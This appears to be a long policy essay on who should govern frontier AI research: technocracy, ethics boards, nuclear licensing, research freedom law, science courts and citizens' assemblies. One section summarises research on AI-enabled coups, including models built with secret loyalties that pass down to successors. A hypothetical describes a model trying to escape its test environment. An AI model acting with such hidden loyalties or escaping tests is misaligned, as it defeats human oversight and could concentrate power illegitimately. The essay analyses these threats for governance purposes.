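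The delegated version avoids the expert/boss fallacy because the body gets its power from a legislature that voters can replace. Estlund also explains why the body's decisions could bind people even when they were wrong. A jury's verdict has moral force because a fair trial tends to find the truth and people can accept the procedure without agreeing on every verdict. Similarly, a company would have to obey an order that mistakenly blocked a safe model, provided the legislature had set up a sound procedure and the company could appeal.

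Legislators must be able in practice to take back a task they have delegated to an expert body, or the delegation becomes a right to rule. If only the body's own staff understood the models, legislators would be afraid to overrule it. But if politicians could intervene whenever a decision annoyed them, they would lose the benefits of the body's independence. Jung and colleagues found that central bank reforms worked better in countries that had not reversed earlier ones. Paul Tucker's rule that politicians may override an agency openly but never in private would meet both concerns.

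This leaves a more modest argument for stewardship. Some AI research endangers people who have not agreed to it, and few people can tell whether a lab's precautions work. A legislature therefore has good reason to let independent experts decide whether a lab has met the legislature's standard, and stop the work if it has not. Tucker's conditions for delegation led to much the same division of work.

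The argument does not extend to giving experts control over the pace of AI. If members of the body came to share the AI Futures Project's belief that AI could replace the best human researchers in 2027, they should publish their reasons and ask for wider powers, not halt the whole industry because of a forecast. A legislature that feared it would act too slowly could grant in advance an emergency power that expired after a few weeks unless legislators voted to renew it.

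Even this version is incomplete, because some of the people at risk have no part in delegating the task. An epidemic that began with an American model could kill people in Kenya or Peru, who cannot vote for Congress or take back the power it delegated.

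## The risks of technocratic control over research

Technocratic control is rule by people whose claim to decide rests on technical knowledge, with little effective public check. An expert body has limited power if it decides only whether a lab has met the legislature's standard. It would have far more if it also wrote the standard, chose which lines of research could continue and could ignore objections.

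People often use the word "technocracy" loosely. Moore notes in *Three Types of Technocracy and their Relation to Populism and Democracy* that writers have applied it to bureaucracy, to elites and even to merely mentioning evidence for a policy. William Henry Smyth, a California engineer, probably coined it in 1919 to mean rule by technicians, according to the encyclopedia entry *Technocracy* (2025). The American movement that adopted the name wanted engineers to run the economy and replace money with certificates for units of energy.

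In *Will vs. Reason*, Caramani (2017) describes a pure technocracy as a system in which voters entrust power to experts, who work out the general interest by reasoning and choose society's goals as well as the means of reaching them. An elected politician may also follow her own judgement instead of her voters' wishes, but voters can remove her if they dislike the results.

Expert advice differs from technocratic control because somebody else makes the decision. Truman's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but he ordered the work to continue. Ordinary regulation gives officials binding powers, but they apply a law that the legislature can change and the courts can enforce. Under political control, politicians tell scientists what to study or remove those whose advice they dislike, as many people think happened to Oppenheimer.

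An institution can drift into technocratic control without any change in the law. If no legislator understands an AI authority's tests well enough to question them, the authority in effect makes the decisions it was meant to advise on and sets policy through its regulations. *Technocracy* treats central banks as a limited example of rule by experts, but a central bank whose mandate parliament can rewrite is much less technocratic than one that parliament is afraid to interfere with.

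### Bernal and Polanyi on planning science

Experts who choose between research projects tend to favour ideas they already believe. In the 1930s and 1940s, British scientists argued about whether anyone should make such choices for science as a whole.

J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer and a Marxist, thought that society should consciously direct science towards human needs. In *The Social Function of Science* (Bernal, 1938), an essay that preceded his book of the same name, he argued that there was no longer any technical reason for people to go hungry or to do more than three or four hours of disagreeable work a day. He blamed outdated political and economic systems. He thought that a serious, well-funded scientific effort could overcome many diseases that seemed incurable, and that neglecting such research was only one step from starving people.

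Bernal did not want officials to give scientists orders. He admired how willingly scientists worked together, and wrote of their community, "Not orders, but advice, determine action." But in his essay he says little about who would draw up the plan, or what would happen to a scientist who thought it was wrong.

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist at Manchester, became Bernal's best-known opponent. He had visited the Soviet Union in 1935 and met Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Communist theorist (Beddeleem, 2019). Fehér reports in *Science and Liberalism* that the trip affected Polanyi strongly and that Bernal's book prompted him to begin the public argument.

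Polanyi later made his case most fully in *The Republic of Science* (1962), where he asks readers to imagine helpers trying to finish an enormous jigsaw puzzle as fast as possible. If each takes a share of the pieces into a separate room, few will fit together. The helpers do best around one table, where each can see every piece the others place and look for the next one it makes possible. If a supervisor told everyone where to put each piece, the group would be no more effective than the supervisor alone.

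According to Polanyi, scientists coordinate by reading each other's results and using them to choose their next problems. No central planner knows enough to choose for them. Each scientist can judge only her own specialism and neighbouring ones, but these areas of competence overlap, so a common standard spreads across fields without anyone understanding them all.

Polanyi also thought planners could not foresee which research would be useful. In January 1945 a BBC panel asked him and Bertrand Russell about the technical uses of Einstein's theory of relativity, and neither could think of one. The first atomic bombs exploded a few months later. That year the Royal Society asked its committees to list neglected subjects so that universities could fill the gaps. Polanyi helped with the chemistry list, found it vague and trivial, and never heard from his university about the list's main recommendation.

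Michael Polanyi wrote, "You can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it." On this view, an authority could stop a dangerous AI experiment but would fail if it tried to assign researchers to the most promising projects. The argument is a better objection to a single national laboratory than to a licensing authority, although a licensing authority that refused enough projects would also steer the field.

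Polanyi excluded research in industrial and government laboratories, where managers already choose the problems, from his argument. Most frontier AI research is of this kind. The companies also hide many of their results from one another, so their researchers often cannot adjust their work to what others have found, as Polanyi's scientists do. Central direction can also work when the goal is clear. The Manhattan Project produced a bomb in about three years, though it relied on decades of physics that nobody had planned for that purpose.

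Polanyi thought that scientists should be subject to some authority. He wanted leading scientists to control appointments, grants and journals, and accepted that they would sometimes suppress original work. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that conflicted with accepted theory. His colleagues could find no fault with them but ignored the results, and Polanyi thought they had missed nothing. He thought the risk of suppressing original work was worth taking to keep out cranks.

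### What happens when a leading scientist dies

*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019) measured how much eminent scientists discourage newcomers. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin identified 452 leading life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, half of them aged 61 or younger. They found the small fields in which each had worked by using an algorithm that compares the topics of papers rather than citations or collaborations. They then compared 3,076 of these fields with 31,142 similar ones whose leading scientist was still alive.

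After a scientist died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison fields, while papers by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. Within five years these newcomers had made up for the collaborators' lost output, and their additional papers were unusually likely to be among the most cited. Most of the newcomers came from other fields, and they used newer ideas to work on the field's central questions.

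Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had used control of money or journals to block rivals directly. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous figure. Formal power may have mattered more after a star's death, when former collaborators could still sit on the panels that judge grant applications to the National Institutes of Health. Among the most eminent half of the stars, outsiders' papers rose by about 14% where few collaborators had served on these panels. The estimate was a fall of about 7% where more had served, but it was too uncertain to rule out no change or a small rise.

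This is good evidence that a field's leaders can deter new approaches without abusing their position. It does not show that science would advance faster without them, because the newcomers moved effort from other subjects and so published no more in total than before. Azoulay and colleagues declined to draw policy conclusions, since a strong leader may help a young field to develop shared methods. They also warned that the results might not apply to industrial research or to fields that depend on expensive equipment, and both descriptions fit frontier AI.

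Still, the study gives a reason to be careful about putting the most famous AI scientists on a licensing panel. Demis Hassabis wanted Turing Award winners on the board of his proposed standards body. If they sat on a licensing panel, a young researcher who thought one of them was wrong about what makes a model dangerous might need that person's approval to run the experiment that could prove it.

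An authority can reduce this danger by judging only whether an experiment is safe and leaving researchers to judge its scientific value. But the two questions are hard to separate, because a judgement about safety relies on a theory of how models behave, and eminent scientists such as Hinton and LeCun disagree about that. The companies have their own orthodoxy too. Several of the largest have invested enormous sums in similar kinds of model, and a scientist with a very different idea may find no one willing to pay for the computing power to test it.

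### Lysenko

Critics of expert rule sometimes cite Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on characteristics acquired from their surroundings. Because he held high scientific office, including the presidency of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences, he can seem to be an expert who imposed his theory on everyone else.

Trofim Lysenko's power came from the Communist Party. Most leading specialists in heredity disagreed with him. The police arrested the most prominent of them, Nikolai Vavilov, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. In the summer of 1948, Lysenko gave the Soviet agricultural academy a speech against genetics that Stalin had edited, and a week later he announced that the party's Central Committee had approved it. Geneticists then lost their jobs and laboratories. Lysenko's dominance ended only after Nikita Khrushchev,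 who had also protected him, fell from power in 1964.

Soviet politicians overruled the geneticists and appointed a friendly scientist to make the decision look scientific. Giving geneticists more protection from politicians would have helped, so the case supports independent expert bodies more than it counts against them. But technocratic control shares one weakness with the Soviet system. Because the state controlled nearly every scientific post, the party needed to control only a few institutions to silence a whole field. If one authority decided who could do AI research, a president who gained control of it could also silence the field without persuading any scientists.

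### Ethics boards

Even officials free of regulatory capture have a reason to be too cautious. If somebody dies because of an experiment they approved, journalists can name the victim and ask who signed the form. Officials are less likely to be blamed for delaying a useful treatment, because the people it would have saved do not know that they are victims of the delay.

Critics' main evidence is the American system of institutional review boards, committees that must approve most research on human subjects before it starts. Congress required them in 1974, after the press revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had observed Black men with syphilis for decades without offering them penicillin. The physician Simon Whitney argues in a book on the boards that they were more efficient before 1998. That year a congressional inquiry concluded that the government could suspend an institution's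 federally funded research over violations, even potential ones, according to Undark (2024). Researchers can lose months or years of work in a suspension, so universities have a strong motive to demand more precautions than the rules require.

The boards' remit also seems to have grown. Federal rules exempt several categories of research, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that many boards insist on reviewing exempt projects to confirm that they are exempt. *Science Is the Thing* (2025) also argues that the boards have become more invasive and asks how much protection is enough. IFP, a think tank that promotes faster scientific progress, blames a lack of competition. Universities usually make their researchers use the in-house board, so a slow board does not lose them to a faster one.

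Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider tried to count the deaths caused by delay. They took ISIS-2, a large international trial of drugs to prevent blood clots after heart attacks, and multiplied the number of lives the treatment saved in a given period by the length of the delay. They concluded that the delay had caused 6,538 deaths. In *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, Hunter (2015) disputes the argument, pointing out that it depends on the delay having been substantial. Hunter calls Whitney and Schneider's article relatively balanced, but says other critics have used it to make far more sweeping claims.

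ISIS-2 was also an unusually successful trial. A month's delay to a trial of a drug that turns out to be useless causes hardly any deaths, and a board that stops a harmful trial saves lives. To estimate the effect of the whole system, researchers would need to know how often each of these happens. Silberman and Kahn (2011), in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, concluded that the burden was real but that the available evidence could not support a valid estimate of its size.

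The benefits are just as uncertain. Abbott and Grady reviewed 43 studies of American boards and found large gaps in the evidence on how well they worked. According to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), neither of the two responsible federal agencies had assessed how well the boards' reviews protect people. One agency aimed for three or four routine inspections a year, and the other averaged 133 inspections of all kinds. At that combined rate, inspecting each of the roughly 2,300 boards once would take about 17 years.

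Some boards are too lenient. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, investigators invented a medical device and sent a plan for testing it on people to three independent boards, which work for fees and have no tie to the researchers' institution. One board approved the plan. Letting researchers choose their board, as IFP proposes, would give boards a reason to be quick but also to be lenient.

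### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear regulators are in a similar position. They will be blamed if a reactor they licensed melts down, but not for the deaths from smoke if a company abandons a planned reactor and a coal plant runs for 20 more years. The American company NuScale spent more than $500 million preparing its small reactor design for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose technical review took about three and a half years.

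But licensing explains only part of nuclear power's troubles. NuScale's first project already had its approval when it was cancelled in 2023, because the expected price of its electricity had risen and too few utilities had signed up. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia received their licences in 2012, but they started about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, largely because of unfinished designs, construction mistakes and the main contractor's bankruptcy.

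The Commission has also erred by being too lenient. In late 2001 it let the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio put off an inspection for about six weeks. Workers later found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Commission's own inspector general concluded that a wish to save the company money had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

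In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy. Legislators can therefore correct an overcautious regulator, but in this case they took decades.

An AI authority would face louder complaints than an ethics board does, because a frontier lab with a blocked model knows exactly what it has lost and can pay lobbyists to complain, while future patients who might have benefited from a blocked study cannot. The authority might therefore be too lenient with the richest companies, especially if a president wanted them to beat China, and too strict with universities and small developers. It could also copy the boards' habit of checking exempt work. If it asked every developer to prove that its model was below the danger threshold, it would soon be supervising thousands of harmless projects.

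### Does the law protect training a model?

Legislators may be unable to give an authority unlimited control over research, because some constitutions protect the freedom of research. Germany's protection is especially strong. Article 5 of its Basic Law makes research free and gives parliament no general permission to restrict it, so a restriction must protect something else of constitutional value, such as life or health. In 1973 the Federal Constitutional Court defined scientific activity broadly, as any serious and systematic attempt to find the truth.

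Even so, the court upheld strict rules on genetically modified organisms in 2010, including a public register of growing sites. It held that the legislature had a special duty to be careful because scientists had not settled the long-term effects. A German law on dangerous AI experiments could rely on the same reasoning.

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research and academic freedom. Any limit on these freedoms must be set out in law, leave their core intact and be proportionate. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice relied partly on this article when it ruled against a Hungarian law that had forced Central European University to move its main teaching out of Budapest. The Charter binds EU institutions, but national governments only when they apply EU law. The AI Act also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research.

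The US Constitution does not mention research. The First Amendment protects scientists who publish or discuss their findings, but the Supreme Court has never held that it protects the experiment itself. Computer code is a harder case. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code was protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court agreed that code could be speech, but let the government restrict what a program did when somebody ran it.

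Training a model means running code on thousands of chips, so American judges would probably treat it mostly as conduct rather than as speech. Developers could reply that they express a view when they choose which data to use and how a model should answer, citing *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that social media companies' choices about which posts to show can be expressive. A rule that applied to every training run above a fixed amount of computing power would have a good chance of surviving a free-speech challenge, because it has nothing to do with ideas. Courts would be much more likely to strike down a ban on publishing a paper about a training method, or a rule about the political views in a model's answers.

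In Germany and the EU, the legal protection for training a model may depend on who trains it and why. A university group that trains small models to find out how deception arises is clearly trying to discover something. A company that trains its next product is doing both research and manufacturing, and a court might apply the weaker protection given to business activity.

A lawful licensing requirement can still restrict inquiry. Suppose a researcher believes that the licensing authority's main safety test does not work, but needs the authority's permission to train the model that would show this. The officials would be judging a challenge to their own competence. If they refused on safety grounds, outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason.

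University researchers already need a company's permission to examine its unreleased models, and the company can attach conditions to what they publish. If it refuses, they have little legal protection, because constitutional rights generally protect people only against governments. A public authority could give researchers more freedom by ordering labs to grant access to qualified outsiders.

### A prize worth capturing

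A body that decided who could build the strongest AI systems would attract people who wanted that power for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. Today, even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI that could do their jobs would remove this check.

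The three researchers identify three dangers:

- Singular loyalty: a leader replaces officials or soldiers with AI systems that openly obey only him.
- Secret loyalty: the head of an AI project orders its systems to build a successor that secretly serves him. That successor passes the loyalty on to later models, until armies and ministries are using them.
- Exclusive access: a few people can use AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

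To show how large an AI workforce might be, Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the biggest AI company will be able to perform about 10²³ operations a second in 2030. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between

10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

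copies. The range is enormous because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. But even a million tireless expert assistants would give one person a great advantage.

An expert body could add to the danger by allowing only one project to continue. Nobody outside the project would then know enough to check its models for secret loyalties, and the army and government would depend on one supplier. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional scientist, Nathan Reeves, whom the US government puts in charge of its single AI project. He replaces his staff with AI that obeys only him, hides the same loyalty in the army's robots, and seizes power, promising a "more rational governance structure".

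A president might also be tempted to misuse early access to models. Testers often need versions without the usual safeguards, and a president could order a government testing centre to hand one over. Since the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic has promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models. This helps officials find dangers before release, but it also gives the executive branch a head start over Congress, the courts and the opposition.

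Nobody has carried out an AI-enabled coup, so the evidence consists of scenarios, the history of ordinary coups and experiments in which researchers trained models to hide their aims. Davidson and colleagues wrote that such a coup would require far more capable AI than existed in April 2025, and they did not estimate how many leaders would attempt one. The argument holds even if few would, because a successful coup might be impossible to reverse.

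Without a public body, power would remain concentrated in companies, which Davidson and colleagues also consider dangerous. They list the heads of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup, along with heads of state and military officials. Company leaders use new models months before the public can, and could demand unrestricted access for themselves. At Anthropic and Meta, founders can already outvote all other shareholders on most questions. Competition between labs offers some protection, but if one lab automated its research first, its rivals might be unable to catch up.

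An expert body could reduce or worsen this concentration, depending on its powers. If its inspectors could examine unreleased models, executives would no longer be the only people who knew what those models could do. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing dangerous abilities with trusted outsiders such as auditors, government testing institutes and representatives of more than one branch of government. A power to block training would not by itself give anyone a powerful model, but officials could use it to cripple every lab except one they favoured. The danger would be greatest if the experts ran the only frontier laboratory, because they would then have the power that chief executives have now, without any competitors to expose them.

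## Ways to keep experts under public control

Legislators could try to limit an expert body's power by letting it decide only technical questions. This is difficult because many technical decisions also determine how much risk other people must bear.

### How sure is sure enough?

The American philosopher Rudner (1953) argues in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that, because evidence never makes a hypothesis completely certain, a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison should demand more evidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for faults. Rudner wondered how confident the Manhattan Project's scientists had required themselves to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable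 chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

The same problem arises when an authority decides whether to allow a training run. Suppose that going ahead causes a harm of size H with probability p, and that stopping costs D, measured in the same units. The expected harm is p × H, so an authority that simply compares the two should stop the run when

p > D ÷ H

To take invented figures, suppose that everyone agrees that p is 0.5%:

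| Cost of stopping (D) | Harm if it goes wrong (H) | Stop if p is above | Decision when p is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | Go ahead |
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% | Stop |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1% | Go ahead |

More research on p would not end this disagreement. Experts can estimate p and supply facts that bear on D and H, such as how many people an epidemic might kill or how long a pause would delay a new drug. But they have no special authority on how to weigh a death against a delayed cure, or how much to care about people not yet born. Some people would also reject the formula and refuse to risk an irreversible catastrophe even when the calculation favours taking the risk.

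Scientists could report probabilities and leave the decisions to politicians. Jeffrey (1956) took roughly this view, arguing that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, then scientists do not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Rudner had already replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%, and that the evidence for this is also incomplete.

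Douglas's more practical objection, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, is that scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results long before they report a probability, and a mistake at any stage can hurt people. Her examples come from studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Some animals get cancer without any dioxin, so researchers must decide how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals counts as an effect. A stricter standard gives fewer false alarms but misses more real dangers, and only a better experiment can reduce both errors.

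Testers of AI models make similar choices. Suppose a tester reads 1,000 transcripts and finds 2 in which the model clearly tried to escape its test environment and 8 that are ambiguous. She can report a rate of 0.2%, or 1% if she counts the ambiguous transcripts. If the law forbids release above 0.5%, her choice determines whether the model can be released, and a minister who sees only the final figure won't know that. The authority should therefore publish both rates.

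Douglas thinks scientists may use their values to help decide how much evidence to demand, but not as evidence, so they may not believe whatever suits those values.

Frontier labs currently make most of these judgements themselves. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, argues that evaluators who judge a lab against its own thresholds cannot reassure its rivals. A competitor might believe everything in METR's report on Anthropic and still think Anthropic tolerates too much risk.

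### Dividing the decision

A legislature can make the value judgement itself by writing a limit into law, as the UK Parliament did with the 14-day rule for embryo research. But a legislated limit can become outdated. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, which in effect set the acceptable risk at zero. As chemists learned to detect smaller traces, the ban came to cover risks that hardly worried anyone. Congress blocked a ban on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, but it did not remove pesticide residues from the rule until 1996.

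If an expert body has enough lay members, they can bring the public's view of D and H into its meetings. An American ethics board needs only one non-scientist among its five or more members, so the scientists can outvote that person, whereas specialists are always a minority on Britain's embryo authority. There is little evidence on how much lay members change decisions. Lay members depend on the experts for p, and may defer to them on everything else unless the chair asks separately how much risk is acceptable.

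Published dissents show politicians where experts disagree. The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk wants scientific advisory committees to be able to publish minority opinions instead of a single agreed recommendation (Oxford Political Review, *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise*, 2024). Her example is American advice early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when officials unanimously told the public that masks did not help, although scientists were debating the evidence among themselves (Undark, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, 2022). She thinks this made people distrust the advice when officials reversed it in April 2020.

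Central banking offers some evidence that dissents are informative. The Bank of England publishes how each member of its interest-rate committee voted, and the economist Petra Gerlach-Kristen found in 2004 that the size of the split helped predict later changes in rates. But a president could also use named dissents to decide whom to dismiss. Because *Slaughter* removed most protection from dismissal, an American AI authority might do better to publish the arguments on each side without names.

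If a power has an expiry date, legislators must decide again whether an authority should keep it. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the US government demand business records under a power that would lapse unless Congress renewed it. Congress renewed it several times before Edward Snowden, a government contractor, revealed in 2013 that officials were using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. When the power next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let it lapse for a day and then ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave reformers leverage only after they learned how officials were using the power.

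Courts can check whether an authority has followed the law and given reasons, but they are worse at judging science. In 1980 the US Supreme Court struck down a strict workplace limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia, because the agency had not shown that the existing level posed a significant risk. The lead opinion suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of death was clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. The judges were making a value judgement that Congress had left vague. The agency did not reinstate the limit until 1987, and workers could legally breathe more benzene in the meantime.

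Three years after the benzene case, the Court told judges to be especially deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. That would include most predictions about AI. *Informed Judicial Decisionmaking* proposes an office of technical experts to summarise the scientific record for judges, which might help them see when an agency's reasons are weak. However, judges would then rely on another group of experts.

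### Science courts

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later called the science court. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) sets out his principles. The court would separate scientific questions from moral and political ones, keep judges separate from advocates, and publish its results. Scientists on each side would cross-examine each other before judges from other scientific fields. The judges would then report which disputed claims the evidence supported and which nobody could settle, and politicians would decide what to do.

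A White House task force adopted the plan in 1976, and about 250 people met in Leesburg, Virginia, that September to discuss it. Critics said facts could not be separated from values so neatly, advocates would try to win rather than find the truth, and the public might treat the court's opinion as final. The leaders of 28 scientific organisations nevertheless endorsed a trial. Then Jimmy Carter replaced Gerald Ford as president, the White House turned to other priorities, and the full trial never took place.

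There were smaller trials of the science court. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, describes a dispute in New York over whether the electromagnetic fields around high-voltage power lines were dangerous. The leading scientists on the two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never discussed their disagreement. Allan Mazur, a sociologist who had helped draft the task force's plan, sent one side's factual claims to the other side, which called them vague and untestable. The first side rewrote the claims, and its opponents found the new list much better. Kantrowitz later held hearings at universities on missile defence and on the chemicals that had leaked at Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State.

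In these trials the opponents disagreed about fewer facts than they had thought, and nobody could settle the remaining questions for lack of data. Mazur therefore concluded that the judges were unnecessary, and that a referee could instead help the two sides write down what they agreed on and what they did not.

Such a list would also have helped METR and Anthropic in their dispute over the pace of Anthropic's research. They were partly measuring different things, and a referee would probably have noticed this quickly.

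Mazur also thought his trials had answered the complaint about facts and values. Participants in a hearing can ask whether leaked chemicals made residents ill without asking what the government should do for them. He is right that this keeps people's policy preferences out of the question. But somebody must still decide how much evidence is enough for a "yes", as Rudner and Douglas argued. If nobody knows the answer yet, the decision depends even more on how people value D and H.

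Mazur also noticed that the side losing the political fight always wanted a hearing, while the winning side had to be pushed into one. A lab that is already free to release its model has little reason to let critics cross-examine its scientists, so a law would have to require labs to attend a hearing before they could get permission to release a model.

Pamuk would replace the scientist judges in Kantrowitz's court, which she considers elitist, with a randomly selected jury of citizens. Scientists would defend two competing policies and question one another in public, and the jury would recommend one. She thinks it makes little sense to debate science apart from its use. For AI, a jury might choose between allowing a certain kind of training run now and waiting until a specified safety test exists.

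Pamuk's version deals openly with values, but whoever writes the two options greatly influences the result. She accepts that jurors would need a better scientific education than many people have, though not a doctorate. The jury's advice would not be binding, which protects the public from a bad verdict but also lets officials ignore a good one. The closest thing to a real test is probably the Cambridge citizens' board on DNA research, though a city official chose its members instead of drawing them by lottery.

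### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group, chosen by lot to resemble the population, that studies a subject for several days and makes recommendations. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one held in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers, based at a technical university in Lausanne, wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing to attend for four days. A weighted lottery then picked 40 who roughly matched the population in age, sex, education and political views.

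The lottery corrected some of the bias among volunteers. People with a university-level education made up 44% of those who replied and 49% of those willing to attend, but 37.5% of the assembly. The lottery could not correct for the 90% who never answered the letter, some of whom may have felt they knew too little about AI.

The assembly's members spent their first day learning about AI and later drafted 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, long-term research funding, support for people who have to change careers, and labels for work made by humans. They also wanted limits on AI's ability to make decisions on its own. The assembly did not set a level of acceptable risk for training a model, although 63% of the people surveyed beforehand were very worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. It had no mandate from the government, and its members presented the proposals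 "in the hope that they will be well received".

Other countries have mostly discussed holding citizens' assemblies on AI. An Irish parliamentary committee included one among the 85 recommendations in its first interim report on AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee recommended one again in June 2026, and its vice-chair was still urging the government to act, as Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. In Edinburgh, 99 people attended a one-day event in spring 2026. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls it a stakeholder assembly, a format that usually brings together people with an interest in the subject rather than a random sample. The report from the event also called for a citizens' assembly. The Citizens'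 Track on AI campaign wants the United Nations to include citizens' assemblies in its talks on AI governance.

AI companies can consult the public on a large scale. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* reports that in one week in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries how they used AI and what they hoped for from it. In 2023, the company had trained an experimental model on principles gathered from about 1,000 Americans, and it was less biased in some areas than the standard model. But a small internal team wrote the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, with advice from outside experts and Claude but not from the public. In 2023, OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways of consulting the public. Landemore, who advised that programme, says it never led to anything on the scale OpenAI could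 support.

None of these exercises appears to have changed a law or a lab's safety thresholds by December 2026. The companies in particular asked the questions themselves and were not obliged to act on the answers.

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans choose constitutions for AI models. The council would spend three months learning about AI, then select three constitutions from those submitted by labs, researchers and public petitions. CAISI's government testers would assess how models trained on each constitution behaved, but would have no part in the choice. Labs that wanted federal contracts would have to use one of the three, and the choices would stand for two years unless new AI abilities made them inadequate. This is a sensible division of work between citizens and experts, but it would govern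 only how models behave for their users, not the risks labs take in training them.

### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that in August, 59% favoured strict regulation because of AI's risks and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

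Americans agree much less about who should regulate AI. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, compared with 61% for technology companies, 51% for federal agencies and 37% for elected officials. Fathom has an interest in this result because it promotes independent verification bodies, but the result may still be accurate. Rose (2026) points out in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that Democrats and independents in one survey had much less faith in the federal government's ability to handle AI, probably because Republicans controlled it. Such answers may change when control of the government changes.

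People can trust experts without wanting them in charge. In the Swiss survey, 57% trusted universities and research institutes to develop and use AI responsibly. But when asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% chose the Swiss government, only 17% chose independent bodies such as expert committees, and 27% did not know. Swiss respondents may simply think better of their government than Americans do of theirs, but a poll showing high trust in experts is still weak evidence that the public wants experts to decide.

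Answers also depend on whether the question mentions a trade-off. In a Fathom survey of 2,036 Americans in early 2026, support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% if the United States had to give up some control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). To measure the public's D and H, a pollster would have to ask about such trade-offs directly.

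### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were among its first signatories. It calls for a ban on developing AI that would far outperform all humans at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support.

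Requiring both conditions would prevent experts from lifting the ban on their own authority, which meets Estlund's objection that knowing more does not make someone the boss. It would also prevent a popular government from lifting the ban against the scientific evidence. But the statement does not name anyone to certify that either condition has been met, and the result could depend heavily on who certifies them.

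A certifier of scientific consensus would first have to decide who counts as a scientist, since surveys of frontier lab employees and university researchers might give different results. It would then have to decide how much agreement counts as "broad". If 90% had to agree, a little over a tenth of the field could keep the ban in place indefinitely. The scientists who write the International AI Safety Report would be better suited to the job than the UN's scientific panel, which has already drawn criticism for presenting too much consensus.

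The word "safely" poses a deeper problem because it involves the value judgement that Rudner described. Two scientists might agree that superintelligence has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe but disagree about whether that is safe. A vote on whether it was safe would mix their scientific judgement with their tolerance for risk. It would be better for a legislature to set the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe first, and for the certifier to ask scientists only whether the evidence shows that the risk is below that limit.

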